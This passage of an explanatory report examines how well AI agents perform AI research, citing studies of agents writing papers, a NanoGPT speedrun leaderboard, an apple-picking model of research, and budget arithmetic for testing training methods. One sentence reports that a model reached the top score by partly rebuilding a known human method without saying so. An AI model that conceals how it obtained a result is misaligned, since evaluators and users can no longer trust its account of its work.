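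Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. These models had the right idea and still couldn't make full use of it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested broader research skills. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus chips for experiments. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

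More money would not have helped much, because the agent spent less than half of its model budget for each paper. It dropped its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, it added caveats to its findings instead of designing a better study. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions, but Kirgis and colleagues describe the rejections as unambiguous.

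Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on an optimiser version of the speedrun. It measures how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed. The one-day figures below are calculated from Prime Intellect's listed scores.

| Model | Gap closed after one day | Best result | Agent time |
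|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

More effort produced more progress here, but at a falling rate. Fable 5 closed as much of the gap in its first day as in the following week. The results show each model's best run, which makes models with more attempts look better.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree, where an AI system can reach only up to a certain height. In one of its examples, an AI system sped up part of the protein-folding model AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human code. Expert engineers said the system used a strategy similar to that of the best humans but executed it better. On this view, cheap agents will quickly find the easy improvements. Spending more on the same agents will not find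 the harder ones, though a better model might.

The labs' own examples mostly fit this description. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026), Sol chose the settings and chips and ran the training script after a brief prompt. That saves researchers' time, but it is a different task from inventing a training method. Wen's survey of the wider field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that some systems can improve how they produce later improvements, but only in limited settings and without reliable acceleration.

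### When a larger budget buys more methods

Return to the lab that tested 100 ideas, and suppose each test cost $1 million. Its first $100 million typically bought a 6.7-fold gain. What a second $100 million would buy depends on what has changed in the meantime:

| The second $100 million | Further finds | Typical total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for 100 new ideas, as good as the first | 20 | 45-fold |
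| Pays for 100 tests, but duplication leaves only 62 distinct ideas | 12 | 22-fold |
| Pays for 100 new ideas, each with only a 10% chance | 10 | 17-fold |
| Pays for only 10 tests, because each now costs $10 million | 2 | 8-fold |

A larger budget should buy more methods when researchers have good ideas but lack the chips to test them, small tests give reliable answers, and teams know what the others have tried. The speedrun meets all three conditions, which is probably why effort and progress correlate so closely there.

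Extra money will buy far fewer new methods if researchers are already short of ideas or can't use the extra chips well. The same is true if models grow, because larger tests can use up the money without covering more ideas.

Even when more spending produces more new methods, they may not be worth the price. A method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient saves about $45 million on a $500 million run, so a 20% chance of finding one is worth about $9 million. That justifies the $1 million tests, but the $10 million ones are worth paying for only if the lab can use the method in later runs too.

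Money can also reduce the risk of long shots. If each project has a 20% chance of success, a lab that can afford only one will usually fail, while a lab that can afford five independent ones has a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Since rivals can often copy a success, each lab may still spend less on long shots than would be best for the industry.

Long shots are also hard to judge while they are under way. A lab that funds one such project a year has about an even chance of no success in the first three years, so managers who cancel the programme at that point will often be ending a good one.
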